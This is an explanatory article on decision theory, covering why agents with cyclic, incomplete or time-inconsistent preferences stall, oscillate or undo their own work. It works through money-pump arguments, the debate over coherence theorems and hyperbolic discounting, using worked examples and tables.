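# Dithering, oscillation and self-undoing behavior in agents with inconsistent goals

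## What dithering, oscillation and self-undoing mean

An agent that dithers, oscillates or undoes its own work uses up time or resources without getting closer to what it wants. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a company, a robot or a language model working through a task. Decision theory, the study of how preferences and beliefs bear on choice, predicts such behavior from agents whose preferences conflict, and researchers have seen similar behavior in trained AI systems. It is harder to establish whether conflicting preferences are the cause in those systems, and even asking that question properly requires some defined terms.

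Dithering, oscillation and self-undoing are all common in everyday life. A woman with a free evening dithers when she compares reviews of two films she wants to see until it is too late to watch either. A shopper oscillates by leaving one checkout queue for another, going back, then switching again. A man undoes his own work when he paints his fence green on Saturday and strips it to bare wood on Sunday, though he has learned nothing new since buying the paint.

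- A stall, or dithering, is a failure to make progress toward any of one's goals although progress is possible.
- Oscillation is repeated switching between two or more options, answers or courses of action.
- Self-undoing is spending effort or resources to reverse something one did earlier, or to make it worthless, with no new information to justify it.

The behaviors can overlap. The shopper who loses her place at every switch is oscillating, and each switch also undoes the waiting she has already done. The behaviors differ in what an observer needs to know to identify them. Anyone with a recording of the shopper can see that she oscillates. To call the film-lover's evening a stall, the observer has to know that she wanted to watch a film and was not simply enjoying the reviews. To call the fence a case of self-undoing, the observer has to know that nobody told the man on Saturday night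 that the paint was toxic.

(Reinforcement-learning papers such as *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) and Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, also use "dithering" for taking random actions in order to explore, which is a different matter.)

### Preferences and utility

A preference is a comparison from an agent's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses A ≻ B for "A is better than B", A ~ B for indifference (A and B are equally good), and A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B".

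A small robot is in a house with a hall, a laundry and a sunroom, in that order, in a row. It likes the sunroom best, the hall next and the laundry least. Its preferences are complete if, for any two rooms, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C always imply A ≽ C, where ≽ means "at least as good as". For example, if sunroom ≽ hall and hall ≽ laundry, then sunroom ≽ laundry. When both conditions hold for a finite list of options, there is a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The robot's utilities could be 5 for the sunroom, 1 for the hall and 0 for the laundry, or 500, 2 and 1, because only the order matters at this stage. Preferences are coherent if they are complete and free of cycles, so that one ranking of outcomes fits them all.

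Preferences can fall short of this in two ways. First, they can be cyclic, as when the robot prefers the sunroom to the hall, the hall to the laundry, and the laundry to the sunroom. No numbers can represent these preferences, because the sunroom's number would have to be greater than itself. If someone offers the robot all three rooms at once, it can't pick the best one, because for each room there is another it prefers. Cycles can arise in ordinary choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a buyer comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She judges each pair of boxes by a different color, preferring box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball.

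An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor finds them equal. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and it differs from indifference in how the agent responds to a small improvement. If a robot is indifferent between two rooms, warming one of them slightly settles the choice, but if it has a preferential gap between them, the same change does not. Similarly, someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda will still be unable to say after learning that one small pyramid would survive. Some gaps close once the agent thinks harder or learns more, but others seem to stay open however long anyone thinks.

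An agent can have conflicting goals and still have coherent preferences. The robot might want both to stay warm and to stay near people, and these goals might rank the rooms differently. If it always trades warmth against company at the same rate, it has a single overall ranking. But Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for merging several rankings can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and also produce an overall ranking that is complete and transitive. So an agent can have a complete and transitive ranking for each goal but not overall.

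### States, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with numerical feedback, has its own terms for much of this. The robot's *state* is the room it is in. Its *actions* are to stay put or to go through a door. At the end of each step it receives a *reward*, here 5 in the sunroom, 1 in the hall and 0 in the laundry. The sizes of the numbers now matter because the robot adds them up. Its *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1.

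The robot starts in the hall, and the only way to the sunroom leads through the laundry. If it stays in the hall forever, it collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γ). If it goes to the sunroom and stays there, it collects nothing on the first step and 5 on every later one, for a discounted total of 5γ/(1 − γ). The two totals are equal at γ = 0.2, so the robot should go if γ is higher and stay if it is lower. For example, staying in the hall yields 10 and going yields 45 when γ = 0.9, compared with about 1.1 and 0.6 when γ = 0.1.

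Two warnings follow from this calculation. A patient robot leaves a room it likes for the one it likes least, which is coherent because it is on its way somewhere better. An impatient robot stays in the hall forever, even though its favorite room is two doors away. This looks like a stall to an onlooker, but it is the best available policy by the robot's own preferences.

A reward of this kind cannot represent cyclic preferences, because numbers are ordered. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reports that in the standard case, where the reward does not depend on the earlier past, such a reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are completeness, transitivity and two conditions on gambles. The fifth, Temporal γ-indifference, concerns how delay affects value. If a learner trained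 on one such reward still chooses as though its preferences were cyclic, training introduced the cycle.

The same account allows a milder kind of wavering. An agent can prefer one policy outright even if that policy is ahead after ten steps, behind after twenty and ahead again after thirty, as long as the comparison eventually settles in that policy's favor. Someone who stops comparing too early will think the ranking is unstable.

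### Why behavior alone does not prove a conflict

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the quiet. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other have their way. The cars look identical from the street, but Grace expects the second one to drive off eventually, once the couple has resolved the conflict.

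Movement is no easier to read than stillness. Suppose the robot goes from the hall into the laundry, turns round, comes back, and does it again several times. Conflicting preferences would explain this. So would any of the following:

- New information. The robot finds the sunroom door locked and goes back. Later it hears the lock click, tries again, and finds the door still locked.
- Forgetting. It keeps no record of the last attempt, so the trip looks as promising as it did the first time.
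- A false belief. Its map puts the sunroom on the other side of the hall, and it consults the map whenever it reaches the laundry.
- A learning error. Training has left it with an estimate of the laundry that is slightly too high when it stands in the hall, and the reverse when it stands in the laundry.
- A goal that rewards the circling. Its designer, hoping to encourage exploration, awarded a point for every doorway crossed, and going to and fro is now the best policy there is.

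The remedies have little in common: a memory, a better map, more training, or a different reward. A reversal caused by new information needs no remedy and does not count as self-undoing under the definition above.

False belief is especially hard to separate from preference, because nearly every choice depends on both what an agent believes and what it prefers. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) formalizes this for choices between unfinished stretches of behavior. In its model, a choice depends on the reward collected so far plus a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from the point reached. An observer who sees only which stretch the agent picks cannot tell whether the agent liked what had happened or expected something good to follow.

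Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing an agent's behavior is not enough to identify its preferences. They treat a policy as the result of applying a planning method to a reward function, and prove that the policy alone does not determine a unique pair. The robot that never leaves the hall might be a good planner with a low discount factor, or a poor planner that values the sunroom highly but can look only one step ahead. Watching it in more houses does not solve the general problem. Preferring simple explanations does not solve it either, because some badly wrong pairs are also simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions about what counts as rational or good, which observation alone cannot supply.

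That is a strong result, but it concerns an observer who has only the policy. People who study trained systems often also have the training reward, a log of what the system had in memory, and sometimes its written reasoning. This evidence is fallible too, but it bears directly on several of the rival causes.

### Do preferences range over states or histories?

There is a further difficulty, which would remain even if the agent's preferences lay open to inspection. It concerns what the preferences are about.

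In the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes an agent that prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and so keeps cycling through the three states. If the states include everything the agent cares about, nostalgebraist argues, the cycling does it no harm. When the agent returns to A, it is exactly where it started, and by assumption it doesn't care how many times it has gone around.

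The standard objection to cycles is that each step may cost the agent money. A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together leave it worse off by its own standards. But if the agent cares about money, the description of the state should include how much it holds, so the agent never returns to its starting state because it has less money after each cycle. An agent that can plan will foresee this loss and refuse the trades. One that can only take the next step it likes will keep losing money, but it would also never cross the laundry to reach the sunroom. On this view, the damage comes from the inability to plan rather than from the cycle. In a footnote, nostalgebraist allows that there may be a better objection to cycles, which is that they leave a planner with no ranking to plan by. That would be a different objection from exploitability.

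One commenter replied that the post defined preferences over the wrong things, and that they should range over whole histories of the world, or over sets of histories the agent doesn't distinguish between. On this view, someone content to circle through A, B and C forever likes that kind of history, so their preferences contain no cycle and they would be rational even if they paid each time around. Grace gives the everyday example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back, and who has not been trapped by the airline. In reinforcement learning, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) similarly defines goals as preferences over probability distributions on finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions.

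In reply, nostalgebraist argued that this defense excuses too much. If only complete histories count, an agent could want something wildly different at every moment without breaking any rule, and well-known arguments about sequences of choices would have nothing to apply to. Also, nobody ever chooses between two complete histories of the world.

To show that the arguments survive, the commenter described a person who likes a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays a dollar to swap every Saturday and every Monday. This person switches back and forth indefinitely and gets what they want each time. Now suppose they have a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, and for that Monday they prefer yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. They swap the red ticket for a yellow one, swap the yellow for a green, and then pay a dollar to swap the green for a red. They end up with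 the ticket they started with and a dollar less. If they care only about the color they wear that Monday and the money they have, they have done worse than if they had refused every trade, and they will agree.

The reply works because its "if" specifies what the person cares about and leaves out the swapping itself. Without some such restriction, a charge of incoherence is empty, since one can always invent a preference that fits the behavior. Grace discusses a general version of this point by Rohin Shah. If any creature, even one that merely twitches on the ground, is assigned a utility of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does in each situation and 0 for doing anything else, it is maximizing its utility perfectly.

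So anyone who calls an agent incoherent needs an independent reason to think that it cares about the outcome and not about how it gets there. Grace looks for that reason in how the agent makes its choices. Her example is an assistant program that offers $5 a week for a gym membership, then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The customer now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. These choices could be coherent if the program valued that exact sequence, or talking to salespeople. But if the process that produces its choices simply favors better memberships and more money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, then the program is incoherent, even if an outsider can come up with preferences that would explain its choices.

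Evidence can also come from what the agent was built to do or which outcomes its training rewarded. The commenter in the forum exchange suggested a test that doesn't require examining the agent's internals, which is to let the agent choose now whether to go through the cycle during some later period. An agent that likes circling has a reason to sign up, while one with cyclic preferences can be led through the same kind of cycle when choosing what to sign up for.

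## The trader who pays to return to where it started

A trader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it currently holds A. A seller offers it C in exchange for A plus one cent. The trader prefers C to A, so it accepts. She then offers B for C plus a cent, and it accepts again. Finally, she offers A for B plus a cent, and it accepts that too. The trader now has the A it started with and three cents less.

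| Swaps made | Trader holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | nothing |
| 1 | C | 1 cent |
| 2 | B | 2 cents |
| 3 | A | 3 cents |

The trader prefers each row of this table to the row above it, but it also prefers the first row to the last, because the only difference between them is that it has less money in the last. This is a pure case of self-undoing, because the trader has paid to get back what it gave away and learned nothing in between.

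Each price has to be low enough that the trader still prefers to make the trade. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so will pay something, perhaps very little, to get it. Without that assumption, the trader could avoid losing money by refusing to pay for any trade.

### Where the cycle comes from

*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. In their example, Mr. S. is choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the higher rank costs him only $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because an extra $1,000 is a lot of money. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean charges $20 for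 each change of contract, and the candidate is $60 poorer by the time he gets his first contract back.

Conflicting goals cause this behavior. The candidate wants both rank and pay but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

Cycles can also arise when an agent settles each comparison by a vote among its goals. Suppose one goal ranks the options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three goals favor A over B, two favor B over C, and two favor C over A. Each goal's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Requiring a larger majority does not prevent this. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, gives a version with 100 options compared in 100 respects, in which 99 of the respects favor each step around the cycle.

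A third cause is differences too small to notice. Rabinowicz describes a lawn that people cross to save time. One more crossing never visibly harms the grass, so each crossing looks worth making, but after enough of them the lawn is ruined and everyone would rather have gone around.

Mongin (2012), however, points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump works only on cycles of strict preference, and preferences can fail to be transitive in other ways. For example, a coffee drinker who cares only about taste might not be able to tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. She is indifferent at two of the steps, so she has no reason to pay for them and never completes a cycle of paid trades.

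### Looking ahead

The natural reply to the three-cent story is that the trader should have foreseen the loss. Someone who doesn't know what the seller will offer next can lose money through ignorance, even if their preferences are coherent. So Rabinowicz and Gustafsson both require a money pump to work on a trader who knows the whole schedule of offers from the start.

Such a trader can use backward induction. It predicts what it would do at the last offer, uses that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and works back this way to the first.

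- At the third offer it would have B and be two cents down. It would accept, because it prefers A to B.
- Accepting the second offer therefore means finishing with A, three cents down. Refusing means keeping C, one cent down. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse.
- Accepting the first offer therefore means finishing with C, one cent down. It prefers that to A, so it accepts.

The trader buys once and stops, holding something it prefers to what it had. In longer pumps of this design, it may buy more than once or not at all, but Rabinowicz shows that it always stops before completing the first round and never ends up with something it likes less than what it started with. A trader that correctly predicts what it will end up with if it makes the first swap will make that swap only if it prefers that outcome to what it already has.

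The escape works only because the seller gives up once the trader refuses. For a while many philosophers thought it settled the problem, but in 1997 Rabinowicz found that it fails against a more persistent seller, who has three chances to make an offer and repeats a refused offer at the next chance. The outcome then depends only on how many swaps the trader makes in total, so the table above lists every possible ending.

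At the seller's third and last chance, the trader will accept whatever swap she offers, because it always prefers the result of one more swap, even after paying a cent for it. At her second chance, refusing would therefore lead to one more swap and accepting would lead to two, so the trader would accept. At her first chance, refusing would lead to two swaps and accepting would lead to three. The trader prefers having A and being down three cents to having B and being down two, so it accepts. It pays all three cents knowing that it will end up with A again. It would have done better to refuse all three offers, but it can foresee that it would accept the third.

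The weak point in this reasoning is that backward induction requires the trader to predict that it will choose sensibly even at points it could reach only by making a mistake. A trader that has just blundered has some reason to doubt its own judgment. Gustafsson shows that if the trader expects accepting the first offer to start a run of mistakes, it can consistently refuse that offer and so avoid the loss.

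Rabinowicz avoided the problem with a different sequence of offers in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a neater one in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). Gustafsson's book calls its version the Upfront Money Pump. The seller first offers to go away for one cent. If the trader refuses, she offers to swap its A for B at no charge, and if it refuses that, she offers to swap A for C at no charge. The dealing ends as soon as the trader accepts an offer. The table is easiest to read from the bottom up.

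| Offer | If the trader accepts, it ends with | If it refuses, it will end with | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, 1 cent down | B | accept |
| Second | B | C | accept |
| Third | C | A | accept |

So the trader pays the cent at once, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. The argument no longer has to assume that the trader would trust itself after a mistake. Suppose it reached the third offer without a mistake. It would then take C. Knowing this in advance, it should have taken B, which it prefers to C, at the second offer. It therefore cannot reach the third offer without a mistake, and the same reasoning shows that it cannot reach the second without one either. Gustafsson also describes a longer version, in which the trader pays more than a million dollars to keep what it already owns.

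Looking ahead therefore protects the trader from the classic pump but not from the later two. It also changes how the trader loses money. In the upfront version, the trader pays but never swaps anything, so it neither oscillates nor undoes its own work.

### Refusing to trade and keeping to a plan

The trader could defeat every pump so far by refusing all swaps, but it would also miss the swaps it wants when nobody is trying to exploit it. Refusing is also harder than it sounds, even in the upfront pump. The seller's third offer is C, free of charge, and the trader prefers C to A, so it can finish with A only by turning down the option it prefers.

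Refusing there is an example of resolute choice, which the philosopher Ned McClennen defended. A resolute agent looks at all the outcomes its possible plans could lead to, picks one it finds acceptable, and carries out the plan for reaching it, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan. McClennen held that adopting the plan changes how the agent evaluates its later options, so it does not experience each step as a struggle.

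Gustafsson replies that this stops looking plausible once someone spells out what the trader is doing at the third offer, and he rejects six accounts of it. Two of his replies seem especially strong. If the trader still prefers C and refuses it anyway, it is choosing against its own preference, and that the plan once seemed useful doesn't justify the refusal. If adopting the plan has made the trader stop preferring C, it has escaped by giving up its cyclic preferences, which is what the money-pump argument was meant to show it should do.

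A trader might instead claim to care about the history itself, and so regard "A, one cent down, when I could have kept A for free" as worse than plain "A, one cent down". Gustafsson answers that once the free option has gone, its loss is a sunk cost, and that caring about it for its own sake is irrational. This is a substantive claim about what it is reasonable to care about, and someone who takes pride in never having been cheated could dispute it.

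All of this depends on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, and not on the options it has already passed up. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes the principle until its chapter against resolute choice. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that assumptions of this kind are very restrictive, though its author doesn't want to defend cyclic preferences. Under the principle, the trader can still remember everything, but it can't treat that memory as a reason for its choice.

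Rabinowicz accepts less than Gustafsson on this point. He agrees that a resolute trader can escape if it can pick an acceptable outcome when considering all of them together, which some agents with cyclic preferences cannot do. But he denies that rationality requires resoluteness. He argues that self-control over time is an ability people have in varying degrees, and that a decision can be perfectly rational for someone who knows they lack it.

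Rabinowicz compares the self at different times to a married couple who share their assets but make decisions separately. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, while the husband prefers C to B. A seller gets the wife to swap A for B, the husband to swap B for C, and the wife to swap C for A, and charges for each swap. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has acted irrationally, but together they have paid to end up with A again. He concludes that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited even if it has foresight, and that this does not by itself prove the preferences irrational.

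The dispute over whether keeping to a plan is rational matters less for predicting behavior than for philosophy, because a machine that keeps to its plans will keep its money either way. The example of the couple also shows that an observer who sees assets go round in a circle can't yet tell whether any one set of preferences is cyclic. Two decision-makers, each with orderly preferences, may be sharing the same money.

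### The pump against incomplete preferences

The second way to fall short of coherence is to have a preferential gap. Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg and a dollar, which is option A. Option A-minus is the egg alone, and option B is the agent's long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but it has no preference between the egg and the album, and adding or removing a dollar doesn't create one.

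A seller offers the album for the egg and the dollar. The agent doesn't prefer what it has to the album, so it may accept. She then offers the egg back without the dollar. The agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so it may accept again. It now has only the egg (A-minus), when it could have kept the egg and the dollar (A).

An agent with cyclic preferences wants each swap, but this one merely has no objection, so it might not make them all. If it settled each choice by tossing a coin, it would keep A half the time, finish with the album a quarter of the time, and finish with A-minus the remaining quarter. Gustafsson accepts that this is a poor way to make money, since the seller may only end up exchanging an album for an egg.

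His remedy is for the agent to refuse the first swap, because accepting it can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A and might lead to A-minus. He then builds a pump that exploits this caution. The agent starts with A and faces up to four offers, and the dealing ends as soon as it accepts one. Again, the table reads from the bottom up.

| Offer | If the agent accepts, it ends with | If it refuses, it may end with | Choice |
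|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, 1 cent down | A, 2 cents down, or B | accept, from caution |
| Second | A, 2 cents down | B | either |
| Third | B | A, or B, 1 cent down | accept, from caution |
| Fourth | B, 1 cent down | A | either |

At the third offer, the agent would take B, because going on might leave it with B minus a cent and couldn't get it anything it prefers to B. At the second offer it could go either way, because it has a gap between B and A minus two cents. So at the first offer it can settle for A minus one cent or risk ending up with A minus two cents, again with nothing to gain that it prefers, and it pays the cent. If it had refused all four offers, it would have kept A without paying anything.

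The argument depends heavily on the agent's caution, which some readers find hard to accept. The agent could refuse every offer and keep A, or take B at the third offer and stop there. Neither course goes against any of its preferences. It pays only because it treats its later choice as a hazard, even though that choice is entirely under its control.

### Thornley's rule

To remove this hazard, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar (A) for the album, the agent refuses to take back the egg without the dollar (A-minus), because it likes A-minus less than A. It keeps the album.

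The rule also stops the four-offer pump. By the fourth offer, the agent has turned down B, so it won't take B minus one cent. By the second, it has turned down A minus one cent, so it won't take A minus two cents. Its later choices can no longer leave it with something worse than what it passed up, so it has no reason to pay to guard against them.

Thornley also argues that the rule never makes the agent act against a preference, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it reasons backward from them. To act against a preference because of the rule, the agent would have to reject one option because it prefers X, an option it had turned down earlier, and then take another that it likes even less than the one it rejected. By transitivity, it would prefer X to everything now on offer. An agent that looks ahead would have foreseen this and not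 turned down X.

The big difference between gaps and cycles is that a trader with cyclic preferences could follow the same rule in the upfront pump only by acting against a preference. By the time the seller offered C, the trader would have turned down B. It likes C less than B, so the rule tells it to refuse C, even though it prefers C to the A it is holding.

Gustafsson had already considered a similar rule, under which the agent sticks to its plan unless it actually prefers to depart from it. He concedes that his money pump against incomplete preferences would fail if rationality required this, but he argues that it doesn't. At the fourth offer, the agent's only reason for ruling out B minus a cent was that it could have had B, and B is no longer available.

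This is a fair reply to someone who says that agents must follow the rule. Thornley, however, asks whether advanced artificial agents will be driven to have complete preferences. For that question, it is enough that an agent could follow the rule and so prevent the losses without giving up anything it cares about. Thornley's argument seems stronger on this point.

### Are there coherence theorems?

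The question matters because writers on AI safety had used money pumps in a larger argument. They claimed that certain "coherence theorems" show that agents are liable to choose dominated strategies unless they maximize expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. They argued that advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies, and so will maximize expected utility.

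Thornley reviews the usual candidates and claims that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not mention dominated strategies, and neither do Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem. Dutch book arguments concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't be a reason to expect agents to have them. The remaining candidates, money-pump arguments, are not theorems because they need debatable assumptions such as Decision-Tree Separability.

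Critics answered in several ways. One argued that a few one-cent swaps establish transitivity, and that an agent with a preference gap between two goods won't object if someone swaps them in whichever direction completes a money pump. The critic claimed that these arguments, together with the complete class theorem, supply the missing pieces of a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that the swaps rule out only cycles, which doesn't establish full transitivity, and that an agent following the rule does object to the swap that would complete the pump.

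Other critics thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any result of the form "if an agent avoids this kind of self-inflicted loss, one can view it as having that kind of orderliness", and there are many such results. Thornley answered that they may use the phrase as they like, but that theorems in this looser sense don't establish the conclusion about advanced AI.

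A third criticism is that an agent following Thornley's rule has gaps in its preferences, but an observer may not see them. Once it has turned down the egg and the dollar, it will always choose the album over the egg alone, as if it preferred the album. The more options it turns down, the more of its gaps disappear from its behavior. Thornley accepted this and gave the exact condition under which the agent behaves as though its preferences were complete. For every pair of options with a gap, it must have turned down something it prefers to one of the two. Whether that ever happens depends on how many gaps there are and how varied the agent's choices have been.

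Thornley has also softened his position on transitivity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but have a gap between A and C. If it picks C when it could have had A, then pays a cent to move up to B and another to move up to A, it is two cents worse off than if it had picked A. An agent that foresaw these offers would avoid the loss, and Thornley first relied on that. He later became less sure that one should assume advanced AI systems will know their future offers. If they don't, there may be reason to expect them to have transitive preferences after all.

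Thornley looks right on the narrow point, since the theorems he lists do not state what others said they did. The critics are right that avoiding loss still puts pressure on preferences, most strongly against cycles. Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't assume complete preferences, but his arguments for full transitivity and for the standard form of the independence axiom do. An agent with gaps in its preferences has a simple way to avoid losses, which is also why some researchers want to use such gaps to make AI systems accept shutdown.

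### What an observer would see

The money-pump argument gives a standard for judging preferences, but very little evidence about how often an agent will go in circles. Gustafsson says he does not assume that anyone is likely to run into a pump, or that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. He needs only the possibility of a pump and the principle that preferences are irrational if they would force an irrational choice in some possible situation.

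A single agent pays its way around a cycle only if someone offers it the right swaps in the right order, each for less than the agent values the improvement. The agent must also either judge each offer without looking ahead or know that the seller will persist after a refusal. If it plans ahead and the seller accepts a refusal, it stops before completing the cycle. In the upfront pump, it pays once and makes no swaps. If it sticks to its plans, it may pay nothing. In all three cases, someone who saw only the purchases would think the agent had ordinary preferences.

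A better test is to offer the agent each pair separately (A or B, then B or C, then C or A) and compare its answers, as researchers have done with language models. This test can also give false alarms. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering, but picks mountaineering over staying at home. To this person, staying at home feels cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If cowardice is what matters to them, staying at home counts as two different options, and their preferences among the resulting four options contain no cycle.

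Offering the agent all three options at once might reveal something different. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if the agent can't justify choosing any option from the whole set, and benign if it can justify choosing one. An agent with a vicious cycle might stall or pick an option at random, and the theory doesn't determine which. A benign cycle may not show up in this test at all.

An agent can have cyclic preferences without circling, which matters for training. If developers penalize an agent for paying to return to where it started, it might learn to rank its options consistently. But it might instead learn to look further ahead, keep to its plans or turn down more offers, while its preferences stay cyclic. The cycle can then go undetected until someone compares the agent's choices pair by pair. Whether an agent that noticed its own losses would reform its preferences is a separate question.

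## The planner who starts a task and then abandons it

An agent can have coherent preferences each day and still waste its own work if those preferences change from one day to the next. Suppose an agent gives full weight to today's outcomes and half weight to all later ones. It is considering a task that needs preparation. Preparing would lower its utility by 1 today. Doing the task would lower its utility by 6 tomorrow and raise it by 10 the day after.

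- Today the whole plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = +1, so the agent prepares.
- Tomorrow the task is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so the agent quits.

The agent has spent 1 on preparation and gained nothing from it. It learned nothing new overnight, and the cost and payment are exactly what it expected. It quit because the cost of 6, which counted as only 3 yesterday when it lay in the future, now counts in full. In this mild form of self-undoing, quitting adds no further cost but makes the preparation worthless.

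The agent has time-inconsistent preferences. They change as a date approaches, so the agent later rejects its earlier plan even though it has learned nothing new.

### Why a constant discount rate prevents reversals

The economist Strotz (1956) found in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that someone who has chosen the best spending plan generally won't stick to it when free to reconsider, even if everything turns out as expected.

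A person who discounts the future may change his plans if the discount depends on how far away a date is. Strotz imagines looking forward to champagne on September 26. If the date matters to him because it is his birthday, the weight he gives it stays the same as it approaches, but if he gives it less weight because it is months away, that weight rises as the day gets closer.

Strotz proved that when the weight people give a future reward depends on its delay, they keep to their plans in general only if they discount at a constant rate. Each day of delay then multiplies a reward's value by the same discount factor γ, whether that day is tomorrow or a year away. As time passes, the values of all the remaining options grow in the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same.

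In the example, an agent with a constant discount factor values the plan today at −1 + γ × (−6 + 10γ). The part in parentheses is the value it will place on continuing tomorrow. The total is positive only if that part is positive, so this agent never prepares and then quits. With γ = 0.9 it prepares and finishes. With γ = 0.5 the plan is worth −1.5 and the agent never starts, so impatience alone doesn't cause the wasted preparation.

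Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up, they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting fits this reversal. It gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + κt), where a higher κ means more impatience. If κ is 0.2, delaying a reward from today to tomorrow cuts its weight by about 17%, but delaying it from day 30 to day 31 cuts its weight by only about 3%.

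*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) uses a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β is an extra discount applied equally to all future rewards. With Laibson's illustrative values of β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the first step of delay removes about 40% of a reward's weight, and each later step removes 1% of what remains. The agent that prepared and quit has β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

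Whether conflicting goals cause these reversals depends on what counts as one agent. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns dividing the income from an estate, each with his own favorites. As with Rabinowicz's married couple, each decision-maker has consistent preferences, and the conflict is between the decision-makers.

### Foresight and commitment

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of people who are biased toward the present. Naive people expect to follow today's plan, while sophisticated people correctly predict that they will change their minds.

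A naive agent prepares for the task and then quits, while a sophisticated one knows it would quit and so never starts. The sophisticated agent is using what Strotz calls consistent planning, choosing the best plan among those it will actually carry out.

Strotz's other strategy is precommitment. Suppose the agent promises today to pay a friend 2 tomorrow if it quits. When tomorrow comes, quitting is worth −2 and going on is worth −1, so it goes on and never has to pay. (An agent capable of resolute choice would finish without the promise.)

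| Agent | What it does | Total, counting every day equally |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Prepares, then quits | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Never starts | 0 |
| Bound by a promise | Prepares and finishes | +3 |

The second agent abandons no tasks but passes up a plan worth 3, so counting abandoned tasks would miss its inconsistency. A better sign of time inconsistency is that an agent will give something up to remove some of its own options, because an agent with consistent preferences gains nothing from having fewer. This test misses naive agents, who see no need to bind themselves. It can also miss sophisticated agents who are unsure what they will want or what opportunities will come up. Strotz uses this uncertainty to explain why people don't commit themselves more often.

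O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who must skip one of the next four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the person gives future values half the weight of present ones (β is one half). A time-consistent person, who weighs all weeks equally, skips the first film. A naive person compares missing a 3 now with missing a 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5, and goes to the cinema. He puts the report off in the same way for the next two weeks and ends up missing the best film. A sophisticated person foresees that he would put the report off in week three, so he writes it in week two.

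Now suppose there is no report, but the person has a ticket for only one of the four films. The time-consistent person waits for the 13. The naive one plans to wait too, but in week three he gives in and takes the 8, because the 13 then counts as only 6.5. The sophisticated person knows he would do the same in week three, so in week two he would take the 5 rather than wait for an 8 that counts as only 4. He foresees this too, so in week one he compares the 3 with next week's 5, which counts as only 2.5, and takes the 3, the worst of the four films.

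### Putting off the second half

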